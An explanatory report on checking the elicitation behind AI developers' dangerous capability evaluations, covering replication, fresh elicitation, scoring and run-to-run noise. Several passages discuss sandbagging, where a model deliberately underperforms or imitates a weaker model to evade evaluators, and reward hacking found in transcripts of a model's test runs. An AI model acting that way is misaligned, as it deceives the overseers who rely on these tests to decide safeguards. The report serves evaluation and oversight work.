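# Re-running AI Developers' Dangerous Capability Evaluations to Check Elicitation

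## Why a low score on a dangerous capability test depends on elicitation

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to serious harm. Developers of the most capable models run these tests before release, mostly on cyber attacks, the automation of AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes common practice from the industry's perspective. The Forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

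The usual cyber test is a "capture the flag" task. The tester builds an isolated computer system with a weakness in it and hides a piece of text, the flag, where an ordinary visitor cannot reach it. The model receives the goal and a way to act on the system, such as a command line. It has to find the weakness, exploit it and report the flag. Software can score the result because the flag is either right or wrong. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models from several companies, relies heavily on this format, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. A developer typically runs many such tasks of varying difficulty and reports the share the model solves.

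In biology, the simplest tests are sets of questions. One common type covers laboratory troubleshooting. A question describes a virology procedure that has gone wrong, sometimes with an image, and the model has to identify the fault. Testers give the same questions to human specialists and compare the scores. According to the Frontier Model Forum, expert performance can serve as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. If a novice with the model's help still does far worse than an expert, lack of expertise is still a barrier for the novice. This reasoning assumes that help well below expert level is not dangerous.

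Scores matter because developers have tied consequences to them. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before release, and strong security around the model. At the "Critical" threshold, it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but was rewriting it by August.

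If a model is below the thresholds, its developer can release it without those measures, based on a claim that it lacks the dangerous capability or falls short of the stated level. For years, such inability claims were the main safety argument in these areas. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it wrote that until then its confidence had come from its models' limitations, and that even without safeguards the models were not capable enough to pose severe risks.

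### What a failure proves

A model that solves a capture-the-flag challenge can do the task, at least under the conditions of that test, but a failure shows only that the model did not do it with the instructions, tools and time it was given. Someone else might get the same model to succeed by writing a better prompt, supplying a missing tool or letting it run for longer.

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let *S* be the set of all set-ups that a relevant misuser could put together, and let score(*s*) be the model's average score under set-up *s*. What matters for risk is the best of them:

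*C* = max score(*s*), over all *s* in *S*.

A developer tries a smaller collection of set-ups, *D*, drawn from *S*, and reports the best result. That result cannot exceed *C*, and it falls short of *C* by whatever the untried set-ups would have added. Elicitation means working to close this gap through prompting, tools, better software, larger budgets or extra training. Under-elicitation means the score is too low because the testers left the gap open. An inability claim covers every set-up in *S*, so one success in any of them refutes it, but most of those set-ups will never be run.

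Successes need some checking too, because the model may have seen the solution in its training data or made a lucky guess, or the scorer may contain a bug. Testers can also inflate a score by tuning their set-up on the tasks they later report, so UK AISI keeps separate tasks for elicitation and for the final test. A reviewer can usually settle such doubts by reading the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. The transcript of a failed run may contain strong hints about what a better set-up would have achieved, but it cannot show the result.

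In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) centre their criticism of evaluation-based safety plans on this problem. Developers pick proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and take action if it succeeds. If it fails, they infer that the model is unlikely to be dangerous. That inference holds only if the testers drew out what the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to make developers state and justify the assumption that their testers did so, and to have outside experts review the justification.

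Developers do not dispute that a low score can reflect weak elicitation. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper on elicitation techniques, notes numerous cases in which people have drawn previously hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass the same test with later ones. It lists adding a safety margin for such improvements, or an expiry date on the result, as good practice.

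### What moves a score

The choices that testers make, and that a reviewer has to look into, are these:

- A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and retries (many sources call it a "harness"), and it raises scores by letting the model act, see what happened and correct itself.
- Tools such as a command line, a web browser or a hacking library let the model run a program or look up a fact where it would otherwise have to guess.
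- Sampling settings govern how the model generates its output; they include temperature, which sets the balance between predictable and varied answers, and reasoning effort, and a poor choice can lose tasks that the model would otherwise solve.
- The budget is the amount of text (counted in tokens, or word fragments), time or money allowed for a task, and a tight one cuts off runs that were on their way to success.
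- Extra attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds: a model that solves a task one time in ten will, over ten independent tries, solve it at least once about 65% of the time.
- Refusals lower a score because the scorer counts a declined task as a failed one, even where the model knows the answer.
- A helpful-only model, a version trained to answer harmful requests too, takes most refusals out of the measurement.
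- A fine-tuned variant has had extra training, here on tasks like those in the test, which can bring out a skill that prompting alone leaves unused.

Whether extra attempts should count depends on the harm. A hacker who tries an exploit ten times needs only one attempt to work, and can see immediately whether it did. A novice with ten different answers to a virology question gets no such feedback and may not be able to tell which is right. So pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, suits exploit tasks much better than virology questions.

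Together, these choices can have a large effect. According to research cited in UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the gains from elicitation are comparable to those from using five to twenty times more computing power in training. Differences in elicitation also make scores hard to compare across companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that developers give their models different scaffolds and tools in capture-the-flag tests, with no common standard. Developers' disclosures have not solved this problem. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports that accompanied Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. All three included the same virology test, but none gave full details of elicitation.

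A model can fail a task for reasons unrelated to its ability. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates what models can do autonomously, published elicitation guidelines that sort failures by how easily a tester could fix them. Spurious failures come from a bug, a refusal or a poor tool. In METR's examples, the scaffold cuts off the end of the task instructions, or the model submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused. METR recommends fixing these problems and rerunning the task, or counting the run as a success. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. For these, METR asks testers to make a good-faith effort to fix them on practice tasks, after which any that remain count as failures. METR also describes an intermediate group, called tradeoffs, in which a fix for one task harms another. For example, a model that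 checks every step carefully may do well on short tasks but run out of budget on long ones.

Nobody can try every set-up, but this sorting lets testers stop once the remaining failures look real. This rule rests on judgement. When METR published its recommendations, it described them as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method.

### Why a developer may stop early

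Elicitation takes time, and developers are short of it. UK AISI estimates that light automated testing takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Manual elicitation for a particular model takes another week or two, and the deepest assessments take several weeks. OpenAI said in 2025 that it could now release better models more often, so it needed evaluations that scale to a faster pace, with occasional deeper investigations.

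The work also needs skilled engineers, who could otherwise be improving the product. METR hoped that a small, experienced team that was already set up could carry out its procedure within a month, but warned that finding and correcting a model's failures by hand might take a lot of effort.

A high score can also lead a developer to add safeguards and restrict access to its model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. A few weeks earlier, as Astra approached that level and after a security breach involving the company's agents, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Cyber at first only to a small group of vetted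 customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

Once a developer has a score comfortably below the threshold, it has an incentive to stop elicitation. Another week of work can only leave its best result unchanged or move it closer to the threshold, and that week costs money, delays the release and may bring new obligations. Even a team acting in good faith will tend to accept a reassuring score when it has a deadline.

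The temptation to stop elicitation early varies by area, and Astra is evidence that developers sometimes report results that go against their interests. Developers can also sell a model's skill at finding security flaws. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Cyber with 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity, as NDTV reported. A company has much less to gain from showing that its model could help a novice make a pathogen. The temptation is probably greatest there, and in any area where a model is just under a threshold.

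### Whose abilities the test has to bound

How much elicitation is enough depends on which risk the developer is worried about. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation that require similar techniques but very different arguments.

Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. The developer appoints a team to stand in for the adversary, and the limit holds only if that team is at least as capable as the people it represents. Redwood Research gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone-wolf terrorists likely to try. No such team can match the whole open-source community over several years, which is a problem for models whose weights anyone can download. If the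 developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can repeat the test as scaffolds and training methods improve, and respond to what it finds.

Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model itself might do in deployment if something there triggers dangerous behaviour that the test did not. The main worry is sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms, so a skilled team of testers is not enough. According to Redwood Research, helpful-only training should remove a general reluctance to do harm, because that reluctance will show up across many training tasks and the developer can train against it. But a model that underperforms on only a few strategically important tasks could pass through the same training unchanged. Fine-tuning on the tested capability may remove this selective underperformance too, provided that the model also underperforms on the training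 examples and the training signal penalises it for doing so.

Barnett and Thiergart make nearly the same distinction. They think a developer may be able to justify a claim of adequate elicitation for human misuse if its testers can fine-tune the model and use versions without safety training, while ordinary users have only monitored access. For harm that a model causes on its own, they think testers would need to come close to the true limit of its abilities, and they see no current way to justify a claim that testers have done so.

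Re-testing by outsiders mainly helps check a developer's upper bound on what human misusers could get out of a model. If a reviewer gets a higher score than the developer did, using methods that a misuser could also apply, this directly shows that the bound was too low. If the reviewer cannot beat the score, this gives some reassurance about what people with similar skill and resources could do, but much less about whether the model is deliberately underperforming in both sets of tests.

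Outsiders can check a developer's result in three ways, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes close counterparts of each. In a same-settings re-run, the reviewer repeats the evaluation with the developer's model version, code, scaffold and settings to see whether they get the same score. In independent re-elicitation, the reviewer chooses the methods and tries to get a higher score than the developer did. In a methodology review, the reviewer judges the developer's testing from documents and transcripts, without re-running the evaluation.

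## Same-settings re-runs and fresh elicitation: what each can show

A reviewer often has the time or access for only one kind of test, either a same-settings re-run or independent re-elicitation ("fresh elicitation"), and can easily read too much into the result.

### Confirming a result and challenging it

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by function. In confirmation, the assessor examines the developer's own work. This includes "replication testing", the Forum's name for a same-settings re-run, and reviews of the methods and of the reasoning from results to conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the assessor examines the developer's safety claims using methods the assessor chooses. In supplementation, outsiders lend the developer expertise or staff to extend its testing, not to check it.

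The closest counterpart to fresh elicitation in the Forum's scheme is open-ended assessment, where the assessor typically brings new tasks as well as a new way of running the model, as METR does with its own task suites. New tasks can reveal a danger that the developer never looked for. But if METR's score on its tasks differs from the developer's score on other tasks, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from elicitation. In fresh elicitation, the reviewer keeps the developer's tasks and scoring and changes only how the model is run, so the two scores are comparable.

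A company can promise outside evaluation without promising replication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety policies, gives OpenAI's framework 25% for third-party replication. OpenAI commits to working with outsiders on independent evaluations if it decides that a deployment needs deeper testing, which its leadership may or may not request. It does not otherwise commit to having anyone repeat its tests.

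An assessor with enough resources might re-run a whole test suite with identical prompts and scoring if the risks are high. More commonly, according to the Forum, assessors concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. One of its examples is a model that narrowly misses a dangerous capability threshold for autonomous AI research. If the threshold were 25 tasks out of 50, one task wrongly scored as a failure would reverse the conclusion for a model that solved 24, but it would take twenty such mistakes for a model that solved five.

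This reasoning works for mistakes but not for weak elicitation, which can lower a score by far more than a few tasks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a type of memory error. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% after a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. The first result would have made the model look well below a 50% threshold.

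The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from critical thresholds, and that models near or above them might also benefit from robustness assessments. But a developer estimates that distance by eliciting the model's capabilities, and weak elicitation makes the distance look larger. A very low score is therefore a poor reason to skip fresh elicitation unless other evidence, such as poor results on general tests of the same skills, also suggests that the model is weak.

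The Forum admits that replication has several limits. It takes a lot of time and computing power. The reviewer may need a nearly identical model version and full documentation, from exact prompts to scoring rubrics, which is often hard to get. Some techniques depend on trade secrets or on infrastructure that the developer cannot safely share. Model outputs also vary from run to run, so even a perfect repeat will rarely give the same score. Fresh elicitation avoids some of these problems, but it needs people who are skilled in elicitation and also know the field, and the Forum says they are scarce.

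### What a matching score proves

Let *C* again be the best score that any relevant misuser could get out of the model, and let *T* be the threshold. The inability claim is that *C* is below *T*. The developer's score comes from *d*, the best set-up it tried. A same-settings re-run estimates score(*d*) a second time, so a match shows that the reported number is right. The re-run gives no information about any other set-up.

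Two developers could both report a score of 20%, even if one wrote a single prompt in an afternoon and the other spent a month on scaffolds and fine-tuning. If both documented their work properly, a reviewer who re-runs their tests will get about 20% from each. The scores would also match if a developer had rigged the test. METR notes that outside evaluators may worry that a developer has adjusted its model to fail the particular tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of the relevant ability. A re-run would reproduce that failure, whereas active elicitation makes this kind of rigging harder.

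A little probability shows how much reassurance to take from a reviewer who tries and fails to beat the score. Let *u* be the probability, before the review, that some set-up within a misuser's reach would take the model over the threshold. Let *q* be the probability that the reviewer would find such a set-up if it exists. If the reviewer finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the probability from *u* to

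*u*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *uq*).

Suppose *u* is 50%. If a strong reviewer (*q* = 80%) finds nothing, the probability falls to about 17%. If a weak reviewer (*q* = 30%) finds nothing, it falls only to about 41%. A same-settings re-run tries no new set-up, so *q* is zero and the probability stays at 50%.

Nobody knows *q* exactly, but reviewers can roughly estimate it by testing themselves. METR suggests applying the whole procedure to a reference model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the score is as expected. It also suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which has been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A team that usually recovers the hidden ability has some evidence that its *q* is high. Redwood Research cautions that models deliberately trained to underperform may do so by a different mechanism from a model that learned to underperform on its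 own, so success with the first kind may not carry over to the second.

The transcripts from a re-run can reveal more about elicitation effort than the score does. METR treats failure on even relatively easy tasks as a possible sign of poor elicitation. It is also suspicious of widely varying results on one task. An agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs may sometimes be guessing correctly by luck, or the software may sometimes be crashing. Such patterns give a reviewer reason to try fresh elicitation, even if the average matches the developer's figure.

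### The order of checks

Running replication tests before METR's elicitation procedure lets a reviewer rule out other explanations for any score gap that appears later. A reviewer who starts with a new scaffold and gets a higher score cannot tell whether the scaffold helped, the developer's scorer had a bug, or the company had updated the model in the meantime.

The reviewer first specifies the model version, which takes more than the model's name. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting the model, its reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and safeguards, and the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost. The version behind the reported score may differ from the one the public gets. METR advises testers who have several fine-tuned versions to use whichever performs best. A reviewer who tests the public version may get a lower score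 only because its safeguards block the tasks.

Before running anything, the reviewer should decide how close the two scores must be to count as a match. Researchers in other fields often leave this vague. *The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering* (2026) covers ten replication studies, only six of which clearly stated the basis for their verdict. One reported a successful replication without giving any basis, so readers could not check it. None used a prediction interval, the range in which a repeat should fall if only chance separates it from the original. Three pooled the old and new data, which can improve the overall estimate but does not show whether the results agree. A reviewer who averages their own runs with the developer's would have the same problem.

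In a same-settings re-run, the reviewer runs the developer's code exactly as it is, including any mistakes. If the reviewer fixed a bug first, the new score would mix the effect of the fix with every other difference between the two laboratories. It is better to reproduce the score with the bug in place, then fix the bug and run the test again, so that the change in score is the effect of the bug.

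Much of the scoring can be checked without new runs. The reviewer can run each side's transcripts through the other's scorer. If the same transcripts get different marks, the disagreement is about scoring. Software can check a flag, but written answers need a judge, and judges differ. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) cites findings that a benchmark score can change when a different judge marks the same answers, and that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Flaws in scorers can also go unnoticed for a while. Louis Thomson used Prism, his tool for automating research on evaluations, to find one in the scorers that came with a published evaluation of AI misbehaviour.

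The reviewer and the developer also have to agree on which successes count. OpenAI gives the example of METR's tests of GPT-5.4. METR's results first suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, which means getting credit from the scorer without doing the intended work. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours, so two honest teams could report either figure from the same transcripts.

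Once the scoring agrees, the reviewer can change one setting at a time, such as the temperature, reasoning effort, prompt wording or token budget. According to the Forum, models can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in wording that the original testers did not explore. If a trivial change raises the score a lot, the developer probably did not explore much, and the reviewer learns this before building anything new. The token budget deserves particular attention. In UK AISI tests cited by OpenAI, which used cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks), raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even the best score was a lower bound.

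The reviewer elicits freely only after this. By then, the reviewer needs to have split the tasks into a development set for practice and a held-out set for the final score, ideally before reading any transcripts. Under METR's procedure, testers fix every spurious failure on the development set and then work on the other major causes of failure. They may stop when they have dealt with all of them, or with the top five if new kinds of failure keep appearing. They then run the resulting set-up on the held-out tasks, where they may still repair spurious failures but not real ones. A much higher score on the development set than on the held-out set suggests that they have tuned the set-up too closely to the development tasks.

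A fair comparison uses the same held-out tasks for both sides, so the reviewer needs the developer's task-by-task results to recompute the developer's score on that subset. A record of the developer's failed attempts is also useful, because the reviewer could then spend time on methods the developer hadn't tried. UK AISI has its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, mainly to avoid duplicated effort.

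### Splitting a gap into its causes

Suppose the reviewer ends with a score *V*, which is higher than the developer's reported score *R*. The checks let the reviewer divide the gap into parts:

*V* − *R* = version + settings + scoring + elicitation + chance.

- Version is the effect of testing a different model, or a different stage of the same model's training.
- Settings are accidental differences in how the reviewer ran the developer's test, such as a default temperature that nobody wrote down.
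- Scoring is the effect of marking the same transcripts by different rules.
- Elicitation is the gain from deliberate improvements in prompts, tools, scaffolds, budgets or training.
- Chance is whatever remains because the model's output varies from run to run.

In an invented example, a developer's model solves 18 of 40 held-out tasks, and the threshold is 20. The reviewer runs the developer's code unchanged on the same version and gets 17, a difference small enough to be chance. The reviewer then finds that the scorer rejected three correct flags because the model had put a full stop after them. Correcting this brings the score to 20. A larger token budget raises it to 24, and the reviewer's own scaffold raises it to 28. The final score is ten tasks above the developer's. Better elicitation added eight, the scoring fix added three, and chance subtracted one.

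Correcting the scorer was enough to bring the model to the threshold, without any new elicitation. If the reviewer had reported only the final score of 28, the developer might have attributed the difference to an unusual scaffold that no criminal would build.

When a reviewer changes settings one at a time, the gain credited to each can depend on the order of the changes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber range tasks when the scaffold used compaction, a way of preserving the important context as a run gets longer. A larger budget may therefore help much more with compaction than without it. A reviewer who tests each change separately could see two small gains and miss the large gain from making both. This makes changing one setting at a time a poor way to search for the best set-up, though it works well for explaining a gap between two results.

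A large elicitation gain does not necessarily mean that the developer was careless. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a pattern in which one study reports low performance and later work gets much better results from the same model. The later work may do better because people have learned how to use the model, put in more effort or got lucky. A reviewer working three months after the developer's test may also have a better scaffold available for free. Whatever the reason, the gain weakens the inability claim. But to judge whether the developer did a reasonable job, a reviewer should use only methods that existed when the developer ran its test.

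### Reading the outcomes

With both kinds of check, most combinations of results have a fairly clear meaning.

| Same-settings re-run | Fresh elicitation | What follows | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | About the same score | The inability claim has support, up to the reviewer's skill and budget | State that budget, and repeat the check as tools improve |
| Matches | Higher score | The reported number is right but the inability claim is weak, and it is false if the new score crosses the threshold | The developer repeats its risk assessment with the better set-up |
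| Matches | Lower score | The reviewer's set-up is weaker than the developer's | Improve the set-up before drawing any conclusion |
| Reviewer scores higher | Too early to interpret | The versions, settings or scoring probably differ | Find the error, and read the transcripts of the extra successes |
| Reviewer scores lower | Too early to interpret | The reviewer's copy of the test is faulty, or the developer's score is inflated | Read the transcripts of the developer's successes |
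| Not possible | Higher score | The inability claim is weak if the extra successes are genuine | Check the successes, then compare the score with the threshold |
| Not possible | Lower score | The reviewer's set-up is weak, or the developer's score is inflated | Ask for the developer's code or transcripts |

The last row shows why the re-run is useful even though it cannot measure effort. Suppose a developer reports 40%, and an outside team with its own scaffold gets 25%. The team can learn almost nothing about the model from this gap alone. If it can also run the developer's code and get 40%, it knows that its own scaffold was the problem. It can then start from the developer's set-up and try to improve on it.

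Reviewers can sometimes act on a mismatch before resolving it. If a reviewer gets a higher score from what should have been an identical test, they need to find the error to know which score is right. But if the transcripts show that the model really completed enough tasks to cross the threshold, the inability claim has failed, whoever made the error.

A matching re-run does not rule out an inflated score, because the same code and scorer will probably repeat any undeserved credit. The reviewer still has to read the successful transcripts. For an inability claim, inflation is the less worrying kind of error, since a model that stays below the threshold even with undeserved credit is, if anything, weaker than reported. Inflation does more harm when it pushes a model over a threshold and leads to needless restrictions, or when people use the scores to compare companies.

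This difference gives a reviewer reason to look especially hard at corrections that lower a score. In its guidelines, METR says that testers should not try to lower the total through their choice of which runs to exclude or repeat. If the score is significantly lower after removing or redoing runs, METR counts this as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

### Taking the developer's advice

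A reviewer who chooses the methods still has to decide how much help to accept from the developer. OpenAI now offers a lot. Its playbook says it shares specific guidance with outside evaluators on how to get the most out of its models. It also asks them to use Codex, its coding agent, as a "common floor" for capability tests. Evaluators may go beyond Codex, but should run at least one baseline through the interface that users are likely to rely on, not only through a stripped-down one.

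OpenAI's playbook also ties the choice of scaffold to the claim the evaluation is meant to support. For a claim about what a model can do, it recommends the strongest credible set-up, with the scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. For a comparison between models, it recommends the same tasks, scoring and budget, with either a shared scaffold or a fixed set of scaffolds that the evaluator chooses in advance. For a claim about safeguards, it recommends the strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of adversary.

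A claim that a model can't do something needs strong elicitation, so a reviewer cannot safely base it on a score from a test designed to compare models. METR's time-horizon measurements, as OpenAI describes them, use a common task suite and a small set of reusable scaffolds. When METR changed its testing software, it re-evaluated models on the new system so that differences between scores would reflect the models rather than the software. That is good practice for ranking models, but a standard scaffold may lack a feature that one of the models needs to perform at its best.

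The main argument for accepting guidance from the developer is that outsiders start at a disadvantage. METR publishes simple agents for evaluators to use, but expects AI companies to have significantly better ones. Without advice, a reviewer may spend most of a short engagement rediscovering what the developer already knows, such as GPT-5.5's need for compaction on long tasks. The reviewer might then report a low score, which would be worse than having no outside test if the developer quoted it as a respected outside body's confirmation that the model is safe.

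The drawback is that guidance leads the reviewer to see the model as the developer does. It contains the methods the developer found, while fresh elicitation is valuable mainly for finding methods the developer missed. In terms of the earlier formula, good guidance raises the reviewer's score but could lower *q*, the chance of finding something new. Mahran proves that adding a monitor to a group makes the group more discerning only if the new monitor can tell apart some pair of inputs that no existing member can. The theorem is not about elicitation, but a second team that follows the first team's instructions seems likely to add little for much the same reason.

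A reviewer can get most of both benefits by first working without the guidance and recording the score, then reading the guidance and trying again. If the unguided score is higher than the developer's, the developer missed something. If the guided score is much higher than the unguided one, the gap shows how far behind an outsider starts, which also bears on what an attacker without the guidance could do. Testing twice takes more time, which may be hard to find in a pre-release test of a week or two.

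Recruiting more people is another way to get independent ideas. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* proposes having teams compete to get the best performance from AI on a task, and reports on two capture-the-flag events run this way. Several competing teams are less likely to overlook a good method than one team working from the developer's manual. This approach suits cyber tests, where the flags are harmless and many people enjoy the work. It would be much harder to use in biology, where the questions may be sensitive and a helpful-only model should not be given to a crowd.

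### Whether any test can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart's objection applies to every method described so far. They argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited them optimally. They add that testers cannot rely on a model lacking one component of a dangerous skill, because it might pick up that component from material in its prompt. On this view, fresh elicitation produces only a second lower bound. If the developer gets *R* and the reviewer gets *V*, the two results show only that *C* is at least the greater of the two.

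The usual reply is that a safety case needs only a human-bounding limit, meaning a limit on what particular people could do with the model. The developer then has to show that *C* is below the threshold for each type of attacker it is worried about, given that attacker's skills, money, time and access.

Barnett and Thiergart largely accept this for misuse by people, as they did in *Declare and Justify*, provided that the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They question whether this condition holds, and think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or under-elicit models. Evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but they may not match a state, and the public does not know what a state can do. Evaluators also lose any advantage from better access to the model if someone steals its weights.

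For misuse, the dispute about upper bounds is mostly about whether the testers are stronger than the attackers, a practical question that a reviewer can help answer. Redwood Research describes this question as a comparison of labour and skills, and points out that when the open-source community publishes a better scaffold, both lone attackers and testers can use it, which helps the testers keep up.

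How to interpret a low success rate also depends on the attacker's resources. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success where testers can measure it across repeated attempts. If attempts are independent, and each costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost is *c*/*p*. Suppose a model completes an exploit in 2% of attempts, at $50 each. A reviewer who makes five attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no success. But an attacker who can see when the exploit works should expect to pay about $2,500 per success, which a criminal group could easily afford.

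There is no agreed standard for how much stronger than the attacker a reviewer should be. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the aim of elicitation as the score a motivated bad actor's effort would likely reach. It describes exceeding that actor's effort as conservative, but probably too conservative to be a good use of safety resources, and leaves the right amount of effort as an open question.

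The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories recognise that assessments should take into account the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the chapter as requiring signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers.

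A reviewer who only matches a single attacker is probably doing too little. Suppose a thousand people try to misuse a model, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of finding a set-up that works. There is about a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds, but a reviewer who is only as good as one of them will almost certainly find nothing. The reviewer has to match all the attackers combined, which is why Redwood Research compares its hypothetical hundred contractors with all the likely lone-wolf terrorists together. For a model with millions of users, more effort than a single bad actor would make does not look excessive.

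Mahran raises a different objection. He describes an evaluator and a model by the distinctions each can draw between inputs. A model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can work out how a weaker model would answer and give the same answers. A model that draws fewer distinctions cannot fake the ones it lacks, and thorough testing will reveal that it lacks them. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but they cannot show that it doesn't unless the evaluator assumes that the model is cooperating. Eliciting harder does not help if the model imitates a weaker one exactly, though a more discerning evaluator might detect an imperfect imitation.

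The theorem shows what is possible in principle. It assumes that the model knows how its evaluator perceives things, and it does not establish whether the model can carry out the pretence. It also covers only the ability to draw distinctions, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient. The theorem may matter even less for misuse by people, because a model that hides a skill from everyone also hides it from attackers. The danger remains if the model can tell the reviewer from the attacker, or if the attacker can fine-tune the model and the reviewer cannot.

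## Telling weak elicitation apart from chance variation between runs

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 10 of 40 cyber tasks, and a reviewer with a different scaffold gets 15. The reviewer may have found a better way to run the model, or may have had a lucky run. Before blaming weak elicitation, the reviewer has to show that chance would rarely produce a gap this large. Then they have to show that the scaffold caused it, because a more lenient scorer or a faster machine can also raise the score.

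### Why the same model gets different scores

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The draw often makes no difference in a short answer, but an agent on a long task builds each step on the earlier ones, so a small early difference can lead two runs to different methods.

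Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured chance variation between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran every combination of three coding models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the highest and lowest scores in ten runs with the same settings ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across combinations. Two runs on the same problem typically diverged within the first 1% of the transcript. In one pair of runs, a model asked to add a feature to Django, a web framework, began with the same 93 tokens. In one run it then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the other it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

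Both of those runs used temperature 0, at which the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory they should have been identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why such runs differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total. A server handles many users' requests in one batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is and affects the order in which the chips add, so the same prompt can get different answers at different times. The server's operator can prevent this by fixing the order for every batch size, but a reviewer who reaches the model through the developer's servers cannot.

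Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to 0 did not make scores more stable and could lower them substantially. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also advises against using temperature 0 to reduce noise. At that setting, a model will always get right a true-or-false question that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always fail one that it used to get right 40% of the time. This turns differences between runs into differences between questions, which repeated runs cannot average away.

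The computer an agent works on can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests of one Claude model, with one scaffold, on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which only the limits on memory and processing power changed. Under the strictest limits, the system shut down a task's environment as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Without limits, 0.5% failed for that reason, and the success rate was 6 points higher (*p* < 0.01).

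Tripling the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors to 2.1%, but the score barely moved (*p* = 0.40), because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut errors by only another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 points because the model could now install large software packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory. Up to about three times the recommendation, extra resources mostly made the test more stable, and beyond that they worked as elicitation. A developer and a reviewer who both ran Terminal-Bench could get scores several points apart because of resource limits alone.

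On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they did not measure this. They recommend being sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their configurations.

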